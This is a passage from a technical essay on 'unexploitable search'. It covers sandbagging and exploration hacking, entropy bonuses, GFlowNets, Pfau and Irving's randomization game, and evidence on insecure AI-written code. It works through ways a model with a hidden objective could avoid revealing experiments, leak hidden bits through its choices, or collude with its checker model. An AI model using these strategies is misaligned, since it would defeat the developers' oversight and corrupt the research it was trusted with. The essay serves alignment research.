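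Buhl and colleagues suggest adding measures against suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods. They don't say what the measures would be, and the laboratory doesn't know which correlation to look for.

### Is this just sandbagging?

The premise that is easiest to challenge is that all correct outputs earn the same reward. According to the sandbagging objection in the comments under *Unexploitable search*, this premise fails whenever an answer leaves out something that a judge could recognise as missing once someone pointed it out, because a direct comparison with an answer that includes it would lead to different rewards.

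The critic also describes how debate could help when the judge wouldn't think of the omission alone. One model gives the advice, and a second earns a reward for pointing out what is missing from it. If the second model knows about the omission and keeps quiet, it gives up reward. This turns exploitable search into exploration hacking, which the developer can look for with the methods Buhl and colleagues list. Debate is an improvement but not a complete solution, because in their sketch the same agent plays both sides during training. If it has a reason to leave something out of its advice, it may have the same reason to leave it out of its criticism.

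In *the no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis*, Joe Carlsmith proposes a general principle that supports the objection. It holds that, with rare exceptions, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then they can get it to do the task with existing training techniques. In an example borrowed from Carl Shulman, a blue banana can appear on a computer's screen only if someone has hacked the computer. A developer who doesn't know how to hack it can still see the banana, and so can train the model to make it appear. The laboratory has no comparable check. It can check that a proposal is sound, but it can find out that D reveals a mistake only by running D.

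It is uncertain how far the principle extends in practice. Redwood Research concludes in *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* that the difficulty of preventing sandbagging depends partly on the domain. It expects that training can easily stop sandbagging in some domains, but sees little hope in others. It thinks careful countermeasures would lower the risk substantially.

The critic accepts that the broader problem exists but doesn't think an omission that a human could recognise is a good example of it. A better example, in the critic's view, is an answer that does well on everything people can check but also does something harmful and extremely subtle, such as adding a security flaw or arranging an experiment so that it gives the wrong result. The critic accepts that some harms may be so subtle that people wouldn't recognise them even with the best possible explanation. Using a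 second model to point out problems also requires rewarding it more for real problems than for invented ones. If a judge accepts 60% of real complaints and 60% of invented ones, the second model has no incentive to look for the real ones.

A reply defending the proposal gives two cases in which research sabotage isn't ordinary sandbagging, one of which is a harmful answer that is easier to find than to explain. The prime-number debate has the same imbalance, since the opponent knows that the claim is false but can't show where the error is. Research advice may be especially prone to this imbalance. Buhl and colleagues worry that research taste is hard to defend by deduction, because some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. A model might have learned from thousands of past projects that experiment D is the one to run, but have no argument for it that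 a judge would accept. Comparing D with A would then produce a tie, and a second model would get no reward for objecting to A.

The other case is harm spread over steps that no reviewer sees together, like the ten wordings that let an attacker in only when all ten are used. If the wordings belong to separate requests, each can win its own pairwise comparison fairly. The objection partly holds here, because a developer could have reviewers compare whole series of answers. That would work for the wordings if one reviewer could read all ten and understand how they fit together. It wouldn't be enough for the laboratory, where a reviewer who read the whole year's proposals still wouldn't know which experiments were missing.

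Even an omission that a judge would recognise can survive training if it is rare enough. Suppose the reward is an answer's chance of winning a comparison, and 70% of the time the judge prefers the advice that mentions the problem. Leaving the problem out then lowers the model's reward by 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3. If the model did this on every task, training would have a strong signal to correct it. If only one task in 100 gives the model something worth hiding, its average reward falls by 0.004, which an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.01 permits. A commenter defending the proposal likewise guesses that everything depends on how much room there is for slightly suboptimal answers.

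In practice, the objection means that a developer should improve the comparisons first, because every difference a judge can learn to see removes some answers from the acceptable set. But the defenders are right that this won't reduce every acceptable set to a single answer. When several answers still tie after the best available criticism, or differ by less than training can correct, the reward doesn't determine which one the model chooses.

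## Entropy requirements and reward-proportional sampling

If several answers earn the same reward, a developer can pay the model a little extra for spreading its choice among them. In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]+\tau H,$$

where H is the entropy of the model's choice and τ, the temperature, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. (H uses natural logarithms here, so one bit counts as about 0.69.) The policy that does best on this objective gives each answer *y* the probability

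$$p(y)=\frac{e^{R(y)/\tau}}{Z},$$

where Z is the sum of $e^{R/\tau}$ over all possible answers. With τ = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely, and answers with the same score are equally likely. If A, B, C and D were the only possible proposals, each would get 25%. A model that never named D would lose 0.29τ, or about 0.029, because its entropy would be ln 3 instead of ln 4.

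*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives a more general version of this formula and shows that the optimum is unique. The debate theorems lack this uniqueness because any rule for choosing among tied answers is compatible with equilibrium. In this formula, R and τ fix the probability of every answer. Neither a hidden objective S nor hidden bits *z* appear in it, so they cannot affect the answer probabilities of a model at the exact optimum.

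### Sampling in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, is trained to give each answer a probability proportional to R itself. It builds an answer piece by piece (*GFlowState*, 2026) and learns how much "flow" to send down each branch.

Suppose a proposal consists of a method and then a sample to use it on. Method X leads to three proposals with reward 0.9 each, and method Y leads to one with reward 0.3. The rewards add up to 3.0, of which 2.7 comes from X's proposals. A trained GFlowNet therefore picks X 90% of the time and then picks each of its three proposals equally often. This gives each proposal under X a 30% chance and the one under Y a 10% chance, in proportion to their rewards. According to *Flow of Spans* (2026), researchers have used GFlowNets to design molecules and biological sequences because they want many different good candidates for these tasks.

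Pfau and Irving discuss GFlowNets as a possible solution in *Unexploitable search* and agree that the optimum leaves no room for hidden information. But a model that samples in proportion to reward can give mostly poor answers. Suppose a task has 10 answers with reward 0.9 and 10,000 with reward 0.01. The good answers have a total reward of 9 and the poor ones a total of 100, so the model gives a good answer only about 8% of the time. Squaring the rewards first changes the totals to 8.1 and 1, which raises this to about 89%.

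Sharpening the rewards like this keeps answers with equal rewards equally likely, but it magnifies small differences. Squaring the rewards makes an answer that scores 0.9 about 1.3 times as likely as one that scores 0.8. Raising them to the 20th power makes it more than ten times as likely. If the difference was only noise in the scoring, the model now gives one answer far more often than another that is just as good.

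Poor answers outnumber good ones by far more than a thousand to one in ordinary text. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, uses this to explain why entropy bonuses help in robotics and games but bring "weak to no gains" in language models. He shows that the reward a bonus can cost grows with

$$\tau\,\ln\frac{V^L}{N},$$

where V is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the model's vocabulary, L is the length of the answer in tokens, and N is the number of best answers. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with $2^{1000}$ best answers, the logarithm is about 10,800. If those answers score 1 and every other string scores 0, the optimum favours the good answers only when τ is below about 1/10,800. At that temperature, a model that never names D gives up less than 0.00003. A bonus big enough to make avoiding D costly would fill the output with nonsense.

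Shen's remedy is to measure entropy only over the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. In a toy problem with 100,000 possible actions, this helped even when only a handful were optimal, while an ordinary entropy bonus did not. As a defence against exploitable search, it fails if the model has already made D unlikely. D would then fall outside the set over which the developer measures entropy, and the model would face no penalty for avoiding it.

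### Falling short of the optimum

Pfau and Irving's first objection is that finding the optimal maximum-entropy policy is probably intractable in most cases, so a safety argument can't rest on that policy's properties. Sampling from the target distribution is harder than finding one good answer because the model has to find every kind of good answer and give each the right probability, which depends on Z, a sum over all possible answers.

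Researchers working on GFlowNets face the same difficulty. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes enumerating or sampling all valid lines of reasoning as intractable. According to *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026), how fast a GFlowNet learns depends on how quickly it discovers the regions that deserve high probability. If the laboratory's model never produces D during training, no sampled reward shows that D deserves a higher probability.

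Near the optimum, biasing the choice also lowers the objective very little. With τ = 0.1 and only the four proposals to choose from, naming D 20% of the time lowers it by 0.0007. Naming D 10% of the time lowers it by about 0.007, which is still within a margin of ε = 0.01. The laboratory would then run about 5 revealing experiments a year instead of 13.

### Entropy over what?

The second objection is that, away from the optimum, entropy can rise without making the answers safer. Pfau and Irving give the example of a model that varies the names of variables in its code. In the program with 1,000 two-way choices, a model could always make ten of the choices in a way that together lets an attacker in, and make the other 990 at random. Its entropy would be 990 of a possible 1,000 bits, enough to meet a 99% requirement, but every program would contain the weakness.

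The entropy of a written proposal is the sum of two parts:

$$H(\text{text})=H(\text{experiment})+H(\text{wording}\mid\text{experiment}).$$

The second part is the average entropy of the wording once the experiment is known. If each proposal can be worded in 1,000 equally good ways, a model that always proposes A but picks the wording at random has almost 10 bits of entropy. A model that picks each of the four experiments equally often but always words each one the same way has only 2 bits. A developer who rewards total entropy would therefore favor the first model, which hides the mistake.

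So the developer has to decide which space to measure entropy over. Developers usually measure it at each token and average over the answer, as *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes. In a proposal of 500 tokens, a fair choice among four experiments adds only 0.004 bits per token to this average. If the AI always picked the same experiment instead, a slight increase in the variety of the prose could easily hide the drop in entropy.

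Measuring entropy over whole answers treats every distinct text as a separate answer. This distorts even the exact optimum when some experiments can be described in more ways than others. If experiments A, B and C have 3,000 acceptable wordings each and D has 1,000, choosing uniformly among texts selects D only 10% of the time.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) tested a similar case on a grid. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. A uniform choice among paths would reach the second about 17% of the time. A policy trained in the ordinary way with an entropy bonus reached both destinations early in training, but ended up going to the first almost every time.

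The third option is to group equivalent answers and measure entropy over the groups. Pfau and Irving allow for this when they mention "a partition of the solution space". The laboratory could group proposals by experiment. Nobody would need to know that D reveals a mistake, as long as D and A were in different groups.

Code is harder to group. If a developer groups programs that pass the same tests, a program with a security weakness can end up in the same group as one without it, and the model is free to choose between them. Finer groups would separate the two programs but would also start to separate programs that differ only in variable names. The developer therefore has to know roughly which differences matter, even without knowing the hidden objective.

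### Training methods that preserve variety

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy typically drops early in training and keeps falling toward zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

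Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the training objective itself. In their idealised model of training, the push on an answer is its probability multiplied by its *advantage*, which is how far its reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose the laboratory's model proposes A 40% of the time, D 10% of the time, and something unaffordable the other half. If sound proposals earn 1 and unaffordable ones 0, A and D both have an advantage of 0.5. The push on A is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the push on D is 0.05. Training therefore widens the gap between two proposals with the same reward, though more slowly as the unaffordable ones disappear and the advantage shrinks. A bias against D can therefore start by accident, without a hidden objective, and reward training can make it worse.

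They conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective and that entropy bonuses only soften it. This is too strong in theory, because a bonus changes the objective to one whose optimum gives every answer some probability. In practice, bonuses have been hard to control. The AI company Mistral reports in *Magistral* (2025) that entropy fell despite a bonus when it trained a model on mathematics, but rose too much with the same bonus when it trained on mathematics and code together. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), a bonus raised entropy, but entropy then spiked after step 1,500.

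More recent methods control entropy directly. *STARE* (2026) adjusts the weight of individual tokens during training to keep entropy near a target. *Long-MDR* (2026) deals with research agents that fall into nearly identical searches. When entropy keeps dropping after reward has levelled off, the method returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes training with a stronger bonus. These methods keep a model exploring so that it eventually scores higher, but they would not stop it from meeting an entropy target with harmless variation.

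Sinha and colleagues' own method works on outcomes instead of tokens. They modify GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their version, IPS-GRPO, first divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, eight reach outcome A, four reach B, three reach C and one reaches D, and each answer earns 1. The rewards become 2, 4, about 5.3 and 16, so each outcome receives 16 in total. In theory, training settles where the probability of each outcome is proportional to its reward, as in a GFlowNet.

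Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems with a known, finite set of valid answers. They measured how much of that set each trained model recovered.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| FlowRL | 13% | 27% | 11% |
| IPS-GRPO | 44% | 90% | 61% |

IPS-GRPO did far better than the others but still missed more than half of the valid causal graphs. The correction can't reward an answer the model never finds. To keep training stable, Sinha and colleagues limit how far a low share can raise a reward. In the best setting they report for causal graphs, they treat any share below 20% as 20%. The single answer naming D would then earn 5 instead of 16, less than a third of the total for A. In open-ended tasks, if all 16 answers are worded differently and nobody groups them, each has a share of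 1/16 and the correction changes nothing.

FlowRL, the weaker method in the table, adapts the GFlowNet approach to language models. The basic version's target is proportional to exp(βR), where β corresponds to 1/τ. The version Zhu and colleagues trained also multiplies this by the initial model's probability of giving the answer. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original proportions. For example, if the initial model named D a hundredth as often as A, D's target probability is also a hundredth of A's.

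On six mathematics benchmarks, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 48.4% when trained with FlowRL, against 43.3% with PPO, an older standard method, and 38.3% with GRPO. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, doubt that this improvement came from matching the target. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate Z. When they replaced that network's output with random numbers, average accuracy on a smaller model rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. In an artificial test where the target had three separate peaks, neither version reproduced them.

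Liu and colleagues' method, GFlowRL, estimates Z from the group of answers that training has already sampled. It trained stably on a 235-billion-parameter model, where FlowRL failed to converge. Another AI model rated the variety of GFlowRL's solutions at 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL, 1.21 for GRPO and 1.15 for PPO. Liu and colleagues say their formula describes the distribution they want and is "not a guarantee" that training reaches it.

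FlowRL is much more varied than GRPO by these ratings, but it did no better on HypoSpace. The ratings measure variety in the methods used to solve mathematics problems with one correct answer, while HypoSpace counts different correct answers. HypoSpace's measure is closer to what the laboratory needs, and the evidence for FlowRL on that measure is poor.

None of these experiments used a model with a hidden objective. UK AISI said it knew of no earlier work on using GFlowNets or maximum-entropy training for unexploitable search.

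### Who supplies the randomness

An even spread of answers doesn't rule out a hidden message, because it fixes only the first term in the mutual information between the answer *y* and the hidden bits *z*:

$$I(z;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid z),$$

where H(y|z) is the entropy that remains once *z* is known. Suppose two models each name the four proposals equally often, so H(y) is 2 bits for both. The first chooses at random whatever *z* is, so H(y|z) is also 2 and the answer reveals nothing. The second lets *z* settle the choice completely, so H(y|z) is 0 and the answer reveals 2 bits. Someone who sees only the answers could find both records equally random.

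A model with a hidden objective can exploit the same gap. The laboratory's model could name the revealing experiment in exactly 13 weeks of the year but pick the 13 weeks in which the experiment would reveal the least, and a count of its choices would not show the problem.

A developer who can see inside the system can do better than count answers. A language model's network computes a probability for each possible next token, and a separate program then draws one using random numbers. Those probabilities already take into account everything in the model's input, including any hidden bits there, so the developer can use them to estimate H(y|z) without knowing what *z* is. Because H(y) can't exceed log₂ N for N acceptable answers, the leak is at most

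$$\log_2 N-H(y\mid z).$$

If 1.9 of the possible 2 bits of entropy remain in the choice among the laboratory's four proposals, an answer leaks at most 0.1 bits. For the program, if 990 of the possible 1,000 bits remain, the limit is 10 bits.

This calculation assumes that the random numbers are independent of *z*. If the model, or someone who controls the server it runs on, can choose them, the network's probabilities no longer describe how the answer was selected. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) relies on outside randomness when it recomputes a model's sampling from a fixed seed to detect a server that has tampered with the output. Outside randomness helps only if the network gives more than one answer a nonzero probability, because if it gives A a probability of 100%, every seed produces A.

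## The randomization game

An entropy bonus rewards any kind of variation, even new variable names. The researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple suggested controlling entropy through a game, and Pfau and Irving worked out a version in *Unexploitable search*. Their *randomization game* has two AI models, Alice and Bob, as players. Alice is the model the developer wants to use, and Bob wins more often if she favours some acceptable answers over others.

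### The rules

Both players see the request, for example this week's question about experiments.

1. Bob chooses a classifier, which is a rule that flags some possible answers and leaves the others unflagged. He keeps it secret from Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the classifier doesn't flag her answer, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob has to produce an unflagged answer with a similar visible reward. He wins if he can, and otherwise Alice wins.

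Pfau and Irving call the flagged answers "evil", but Bob may flag an answer for any reason, and he will usually flag good ones. The fourth rule stops him from flagging every answer.

The paper doesn't define "similar" precisely, and a strict reading lets Alice cheat. Suppose Bob leaves only proposal B unflagged and Alice answers with nonsense. Bob's classifier flags the nonsense, but B scores far higher, so Bob has no unflagged answer with a similar score and Alice wins. Letting Bob use any unflagged answer that scores about as high or higher would fix this. For simplicity, the analysis below instead lets Alice choose only from the acceptable set and treats all N answers in it as having the same score.

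### The equilibrium for unlimited computation

Suppose first that both players can find all N acceptable answers and that Bob can use any classifier. At equilibrium, Bob picks one answer uniformly at random and flags the rest, and Alice also picks her answer uniformly at random. She wins with probability 1/N.

Let *k* be the number of acceptable answers that Bob leaves unflagged. If Alice chooses uniformly, she wins with probability *k*/N when *k* ≥ 1. When *k* = 0, she always wins because Bob has no answer to produce. Bob therefore does best with *k* = 1, so Alice can guarantee herself a 1/N chance of winning. Bob can also hold her to 1/N by choosing one answer uniformly to leave unflagged, because every answer she could give then has a 1/N chance of being the right one. When both play this way, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

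No other equilibrium exists. Let $w(y)$ be Alice's chance of winning with answer *y* against some strategy of Bob's. Adding this up over all N answers gives the average size of Bob's unflagged set:

$$\sum_{y} w(y)=\mathbb{E}[k],$$

where an empty set counts as N, since every answer then wins. To hold Alice to 1/N, Bob has to keep every $w(y)$ at or below 1/N, so the sum can't exceed 1. But each set counts for at least 1. The average is therefore exactly 1, which means that Bob always leaves one answer unflagged and that every $w(y)$ equals 1/N. Alice's half is shorter. If she gave any answer less than 1/N of the time, Bob could leave only that one unflagged and push her below 1/N. So she has to give each answer at least 1/N of the time, and with N answers that leaves only the uniform choice.

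With the laboratory's four proposals, Alice wins a quarter of the rounds at equilibrium. If she never names D, Bob can win every round by flagging every proposal except D. If she names D 10% of the time, the same classifier wins him 90% of the rounds, instead of the 75% he wins at equilibrium. The game can therefore penalize Alice for avoiding D even if nobody knows why D matters, which the scientist's marks could not do. But the penalty depends on Bob noticing that she avoids D. While he keeps to his equilibrium strategy, she wins a quarter of the rounds whatever she names, just as any move does equally well in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays at random.

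In the original post, Bob's strategy is written as a uniform choice among the indicators $\mathbf{1}[Y=y_i]$. The indicator has to mark the one answer that Bob does *not* flag, even though the classifier is supposed to pick out "evil" answers. This fits the post's proof sketch, which works with the answers classified as non-evil. If Bob instead flagged only $y_i$, one proposal in four, he would win 1/4 of the time, when he could win 3/4.

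### Why this gains nothing over maximum entropy

Pfau and Irving point out that maximum-entropy training, at its optimum, would also produce a uniform choice over the acceptable set. The unlimited game leads to the same policy and is no easier to solve.

The connection between entropy and games is older than their proposal. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, build on work by Grünwald and Dawid from 2004 to show that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is equivalent to a zero-sum game against an adversary who changes the reward. The adversary picks a probability $q(y)$ for each answer, and the model then earns

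$$r(y)-\ln q(y).$$

The model gets more reward for answers that the adversary thought unlikely, so the adversary's best choice of *q* is an accurate prediction of what the model will do. The model's expected reward is then its ordinary reward plus its entropy. In the paper's example, one option has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1. A model that always takes the first is guaranteed an expected reward of only 2, but one that takes it 73% of the time is guaranteed about 2.31.

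They also tested whether play alone would find the solution. On problems with five options, maximum-entropy training converged to the best worst-case policy. Fictitious play, in which each side keeps responding to the other's average past behaviour, failed unless it was given the rewards of options it hadn't picked. The experiment was small and used a different game, but it is mildly discouraging for Pfau and Irving, who want to replace an entropy term with two players.

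The win-or-lose payoff also causes a problem near equilibrium. Suppose the laboratory has 100 acceptable proposals, Alice always names A, and Bob leaves one of the 100 unflagged at random. Alice wins 1% of the time and can't improve on that. Bob wins 99% of the time and could reach 100% by never leaving A unflagged. Neither player can gain more than 0.01, so this is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.01, even though Alice isn't randomizing at all. Whenever N is at least 1/ε, the unlimited game allows this. Pfau and Irving asked for a game whose *approximate* equilibria prevent exploitation, and this version doesn't meet that standard for large acceptable sets. (Eysenbach and Levine's payoff does better here. A model that always named A would lose the whole entropy term, ln 100 or about 4.6.)

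The developer could instead require Alice's guaranteed chance of winning to be within, say, 10% of 1/N. She would then have to use every acceptable answer, since leaving out even one would let Bob reduce her chance of winning to zero. But training would have to find every answer, which is hopeless for a program with $2^{1000}$ correct versions.

### Prompts as classifiers

Pfau and Irving mainly hope to give Bob fewer classifiers. One way is to let him write only short prompts, which a language model turns into classifiers.

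Multiplying a language model's probabilities for the successive tokens of a text gives the probability of the whole text. The developer calculates this twice for Alice's answer *y*, once with only the request *x* in front of it and once with Bob's prompt *E* added. The classifier flags the answer if the prompt makes it less likely:

$$p(y\mid x,E)<p(y\mid x).$$

Suppose D is the only proposal that uses samples from an old freezer, and Bob's prompt is "Use the samples from the old freezer." The prompt might make the words "old freezer" in D's text 50 times as likely and leave the rest of the text about as likely as before. D's probability goes up, so the classifier doesn't flag it. Proposal A asks for new samples, which the prompt makes less likely, so the classifier flags A. Bob can then give the same prompt to a model and have it write D, which satisfies the fourth rule.

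Bob doesn't have to know that the old samples would expose a mistake. A commenter defending the proposal makes this point about harmful answers that are hard to explain. Bob's classifiers can work indirectly, by forcing Alice to spread her choices over answers that differ in substance. The commenter's example is a request to improve a red-teaming algorithm, which searches for ways to make a system misbehave, and one classifier might be "Your solution must draw on paper X."

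Using prompts this way also means that Bob and Alice never have to talk to each other. The developer therefore doesn't need to train them on long dialogues, which would be necessary if Bob had to judge Alice's answers in conversation.

The benefit is easiest to see when the same experiment can be worded in many ways. Suppose each of the four proposals has 1,000 acceptable wordings. With unlimited classifiers, Bob would leave one of 4,000 texts unflagged, and Alice could stop naming D while lowering her chance of winning by at most 1/4,000. If Bob has only four prompts, one for each experiment, she wins a quarter of the time at equilibrium, and never naming D would reduce her chance of winning to zero. She can word her proposals however she likes. If D has fewer wordings than the others, she still has to name it 25% of the time, whereas maximizing entropy over texts would make her name it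 less often.

Pfau and Irving also expect faster convergence, because Bob no longer spends effort on irrelevant features. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of a program's variables, for instance. They argue that the speed-up over token-level entropy penalties would be exponential if a prompt can describe every property relevant to safety in a length that grows only with the logarithm of the answer's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens but only $10^{50}$ prompts of 10 tokens. Doubling the length of the answers squares the number of possible texts, while the prompts need only one more token, which multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000.

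I would expect that last claim to need some care in practice, because the classifier counts *any* fall in probability.

A prompt of random words slightly raises or lowers the probability of almost every text, so the resulting classifier may still divide answers by their wording. Flagging an answer only when its probability falls by some minimum factor might help.

### How much a limited Bob can guarantee

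A comment under *Unexploitable search* argues heuristically that Bob limits how often Alice can serve any one side goal, and that the limit is the value of the game. This holds exactly under one condition. Let *v* be Alice's chance of winning at equilibrium, and suppose Bob has a classifier that flags every answer serving the hidden objective S but leaves some acceptable answer unflagged. Alice loses to this classifier whenever she serves S. In an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε, her chance of winning against any of Bob's classifiers is at least *v* − 2ε. Therefore

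$$P(\text{Alice serves } S)\le 1-v+2\varepsilon.$$

For the laboratory with four prompts, *v* is 1/4. With ε = 0.01, Alice can avoid D at most 77% of the time, so the laboratory gets about 12 revealing experiments a year instead of none.

The limit gets weaker as Bob's prompts get more specific. If one prompt can fix seven independent two-way features of an answer, Bob can single out any of 128 combinations, and *v* falls to 1/128. That is less than 0.01, so Alice can again give the same answer every time in an approximate equilibrium. Bob also has a reason to be specific, because he wins more often when he leaves fewer answers unflagged. A developer would therefore have to choose the set of prompts carefully, and limiting only their length may not be enough.

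### What no short prompt describes

The guarantee also depends on Bob having a prompt that separates answers serving S from the rest. Pfau and Irving explicitly assume that short prompts can distinguish all the harmful outputs. If this assumption is false, the game offers no protection. Suppose half of the correct programs contain a subtle weakness, and each of Bob's prompts flags the same share of weak programs as sound ones. Alice can then write only weak programs without changing her chance of winning against any prompt.

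A theorem from the 1990s gives a more general reason why a limited Bob can't make Alice use the whole acceptable set. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that if an opponent has *c* options, a player can come within ε of the best possible result by choosing uniformly from a list of about

$$\frac{\ln c}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

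options. The proof draws the list at random from the player's optimal strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, any one of the opponent's options is unlikely to do much better against the list than against the full strategy. Once the list is long enough, that chance is below 1/*c*, so at least one list must hold up against all *c* options together.

If Bob has $10^{50}$ prompts and ε is 0.1, a list of 5,757 answers is enough, even when there are $2^{1000}$ acceptable programs. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* shows that for some games a much shorter list is not enough, so a limited Bob can still force some variety.

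A short list is fine if the answers on it differ in every way that matters, since prompts are used in order to ignore the other differences. A short list is a bigger problem for preventing hidden messages. A uniform choice from 5,757 answers has about 12.5 bits of entropy, and Alice could use a different list for each message. The earlier limit on leakage, log₂ N − H(y|z), would then be about 987 of the 1,000 bits. Pfau and Irving set hidden messages aside when they introduce the game, and the game seems unlikely to prevent them if the prompts are short.

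### Collusion between Alice and Bob

Unlike an entropy bonus, this game depends on a second model's cooperation. Pfau and Irving warn that Alice and Bob might collude in exploration hacking if they share misaligned goals.

In the laboratory, Alice might name only A, B and C, and Bob might always leave one of those three unflagged. They would then be playing the equilibrium of a three-proposal game, and Alice would win a third of the rounds. Training would not push her toward D, because Bob would always flag it. If Alice and Bob were copies of one model with the same reason to avoid D, they could arrive at this without communicating.

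Bob gives up reward by colluding, which makes the collusion easier to detect than ordinary exploitable search. He wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by leaving only D unflagged. The developer could freeze Alice and train a new Bob against her, much as Buhl and colleagues suggest for debate, and see whether the new Bob wins more often. With 100 proposals, however, Bob would give up only about one percentage point by ignoring D. The new Bob would also need to lack the shared goal and be capable enough to find D.

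### Players with limited computing power

Real models can't find every acceptable answer or sample uniformly from the full set. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting each player to strategies that are easier to compute than uniform sampling, perhaps starting with a Bob whose classifiers are circuits of limited size. They think such limits are easier to introduce with the game than with an entropy term, but it is "not clear to us", they write, whether the game handles them gracefully.

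Limits on either player's abilities can let Alice keep avoiding D. If Bob can recognise D but can't write it, he fails the fourth rule, and Alice wins even though his classifier flagged her answer. If Alice can't find D, Bob wins by leaving only D unflagged, and she has no better strategy available. The record of play would be the same if Alice were only pretending that she couldn't find D.

The closest known results concern *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network is trained to tell them from real ones. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator with *p* parameters can't reliably distinguish a varied distribution from one with only about *p*/ε² different outputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 100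 million images. Training the discriminator on more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size. In a rough experiment, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) found that the variety of a generator's images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.

These results suggest that a small Bob would not penalize an Alice whose answers lack variety, but they aren't conclusive, because a discriminator compares generated images with real ones, whereas Bob has no reference distribution and must commit to a classifier before Alice answers. However, *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that discriminators designed for a particular family of generators can, in principle, reduce the loss of variety. In the randomization game, that would mean choosing Bob's classifiers to suit what Alice can produce.

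Since 2025, nobody seems to have proved or refuted that the game works for players with limited computing power. Game theorists have studied a related limit, on randomness rather than computation. *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes work by Neyman and Okada on repeated zero-sum games in which one player's strategy has bounded entropy and the opponent is unrestricted. They measured how much a player loses by being too predictable against an opponent who can exploit every pattern. Bob, however, if restricted to short prompts, can exploit only the patterns his prompts describe.

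## Whether a random acceptable answer is a safe one

Even if the randomization game worked perfectly and Alice picked uniformly from the acceptable set, her answers would be only as safe as that set is on average. If most programs that pass the tests contain a weakness the tests miss, most of hers will too.

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving begin with the *weak goal* of making the probability of a bad output ½. To reach it, they need the *symmetric solutions assumption* that near every bad output lies a good one with similar visible reward. This would hold, for example, if every bad output were a good output plus a few subtle flaws that someone could remove "surgically" with little loss of visible reward. They conclude that an AI choosing uniformly at random among acceptable outputs would pick a good one at least half the time. They don't define "near", which they say a finer analysis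 would have to do.

### Counting good neighbours

If each bad answer can be paired with a different good neighbour, there are at least as many good answers as bad ones, so a random pick is good at least half the time. The assumption alone does not guarantee this, because several bad answers may share a good neighbour. If up to *m* bad answers are paired with the same good one, the guarantee drops to 1/(*m* + 1).

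A program might have ten places where a subtle flaw would pass the check. Each place either has its flaw or doesn't, so there are 1,024 passing versions, and only one is flawless. Removing the flaws from any of the other 1,023 produces that version. Every bad answer therefore has a good one near it, as the assumption requires, but a random choice is flawless only about 0.1% of the time. Defining "near" more strictly, as one repair away, doesn't help, because then only the ten versions with a single flaw are near a good answer, and the assumption is false for the other 1,013.

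Adding harmless variation doesn't change the fraction of programs that are flawless, as long as every version has equally many variants. If five more places each allow either of two variable names, each version comes in 32 forms, and 32 programs out of 32,768 are flawless, which is still 1 in 1,024. The fraction can change if there are more ways to write safe code than flawed code, or the reverse. If a programmer can write the safe option at each place in four ways and the flawed option in only one, then $(4/5)^{10}$, or about 11%, of the programs are flawless. For half the programs to be flawless, the safe ways would have to outnumber the flawed ways by about 14 to 1 at every place.

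This arithmetic doesn't settle what real acceptable sets look like, but tests of AI-written code give some indication. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading AI agents 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded. The agents wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but their code was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their best-performing setup, 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure.

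One task was to write a service that imports archives of files in YAML, a common data format. The agent Kimi-K3 used a YAML library's default parser, which lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of program object to create. Its code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Two other agents used the same library's safe parser and passed every test.

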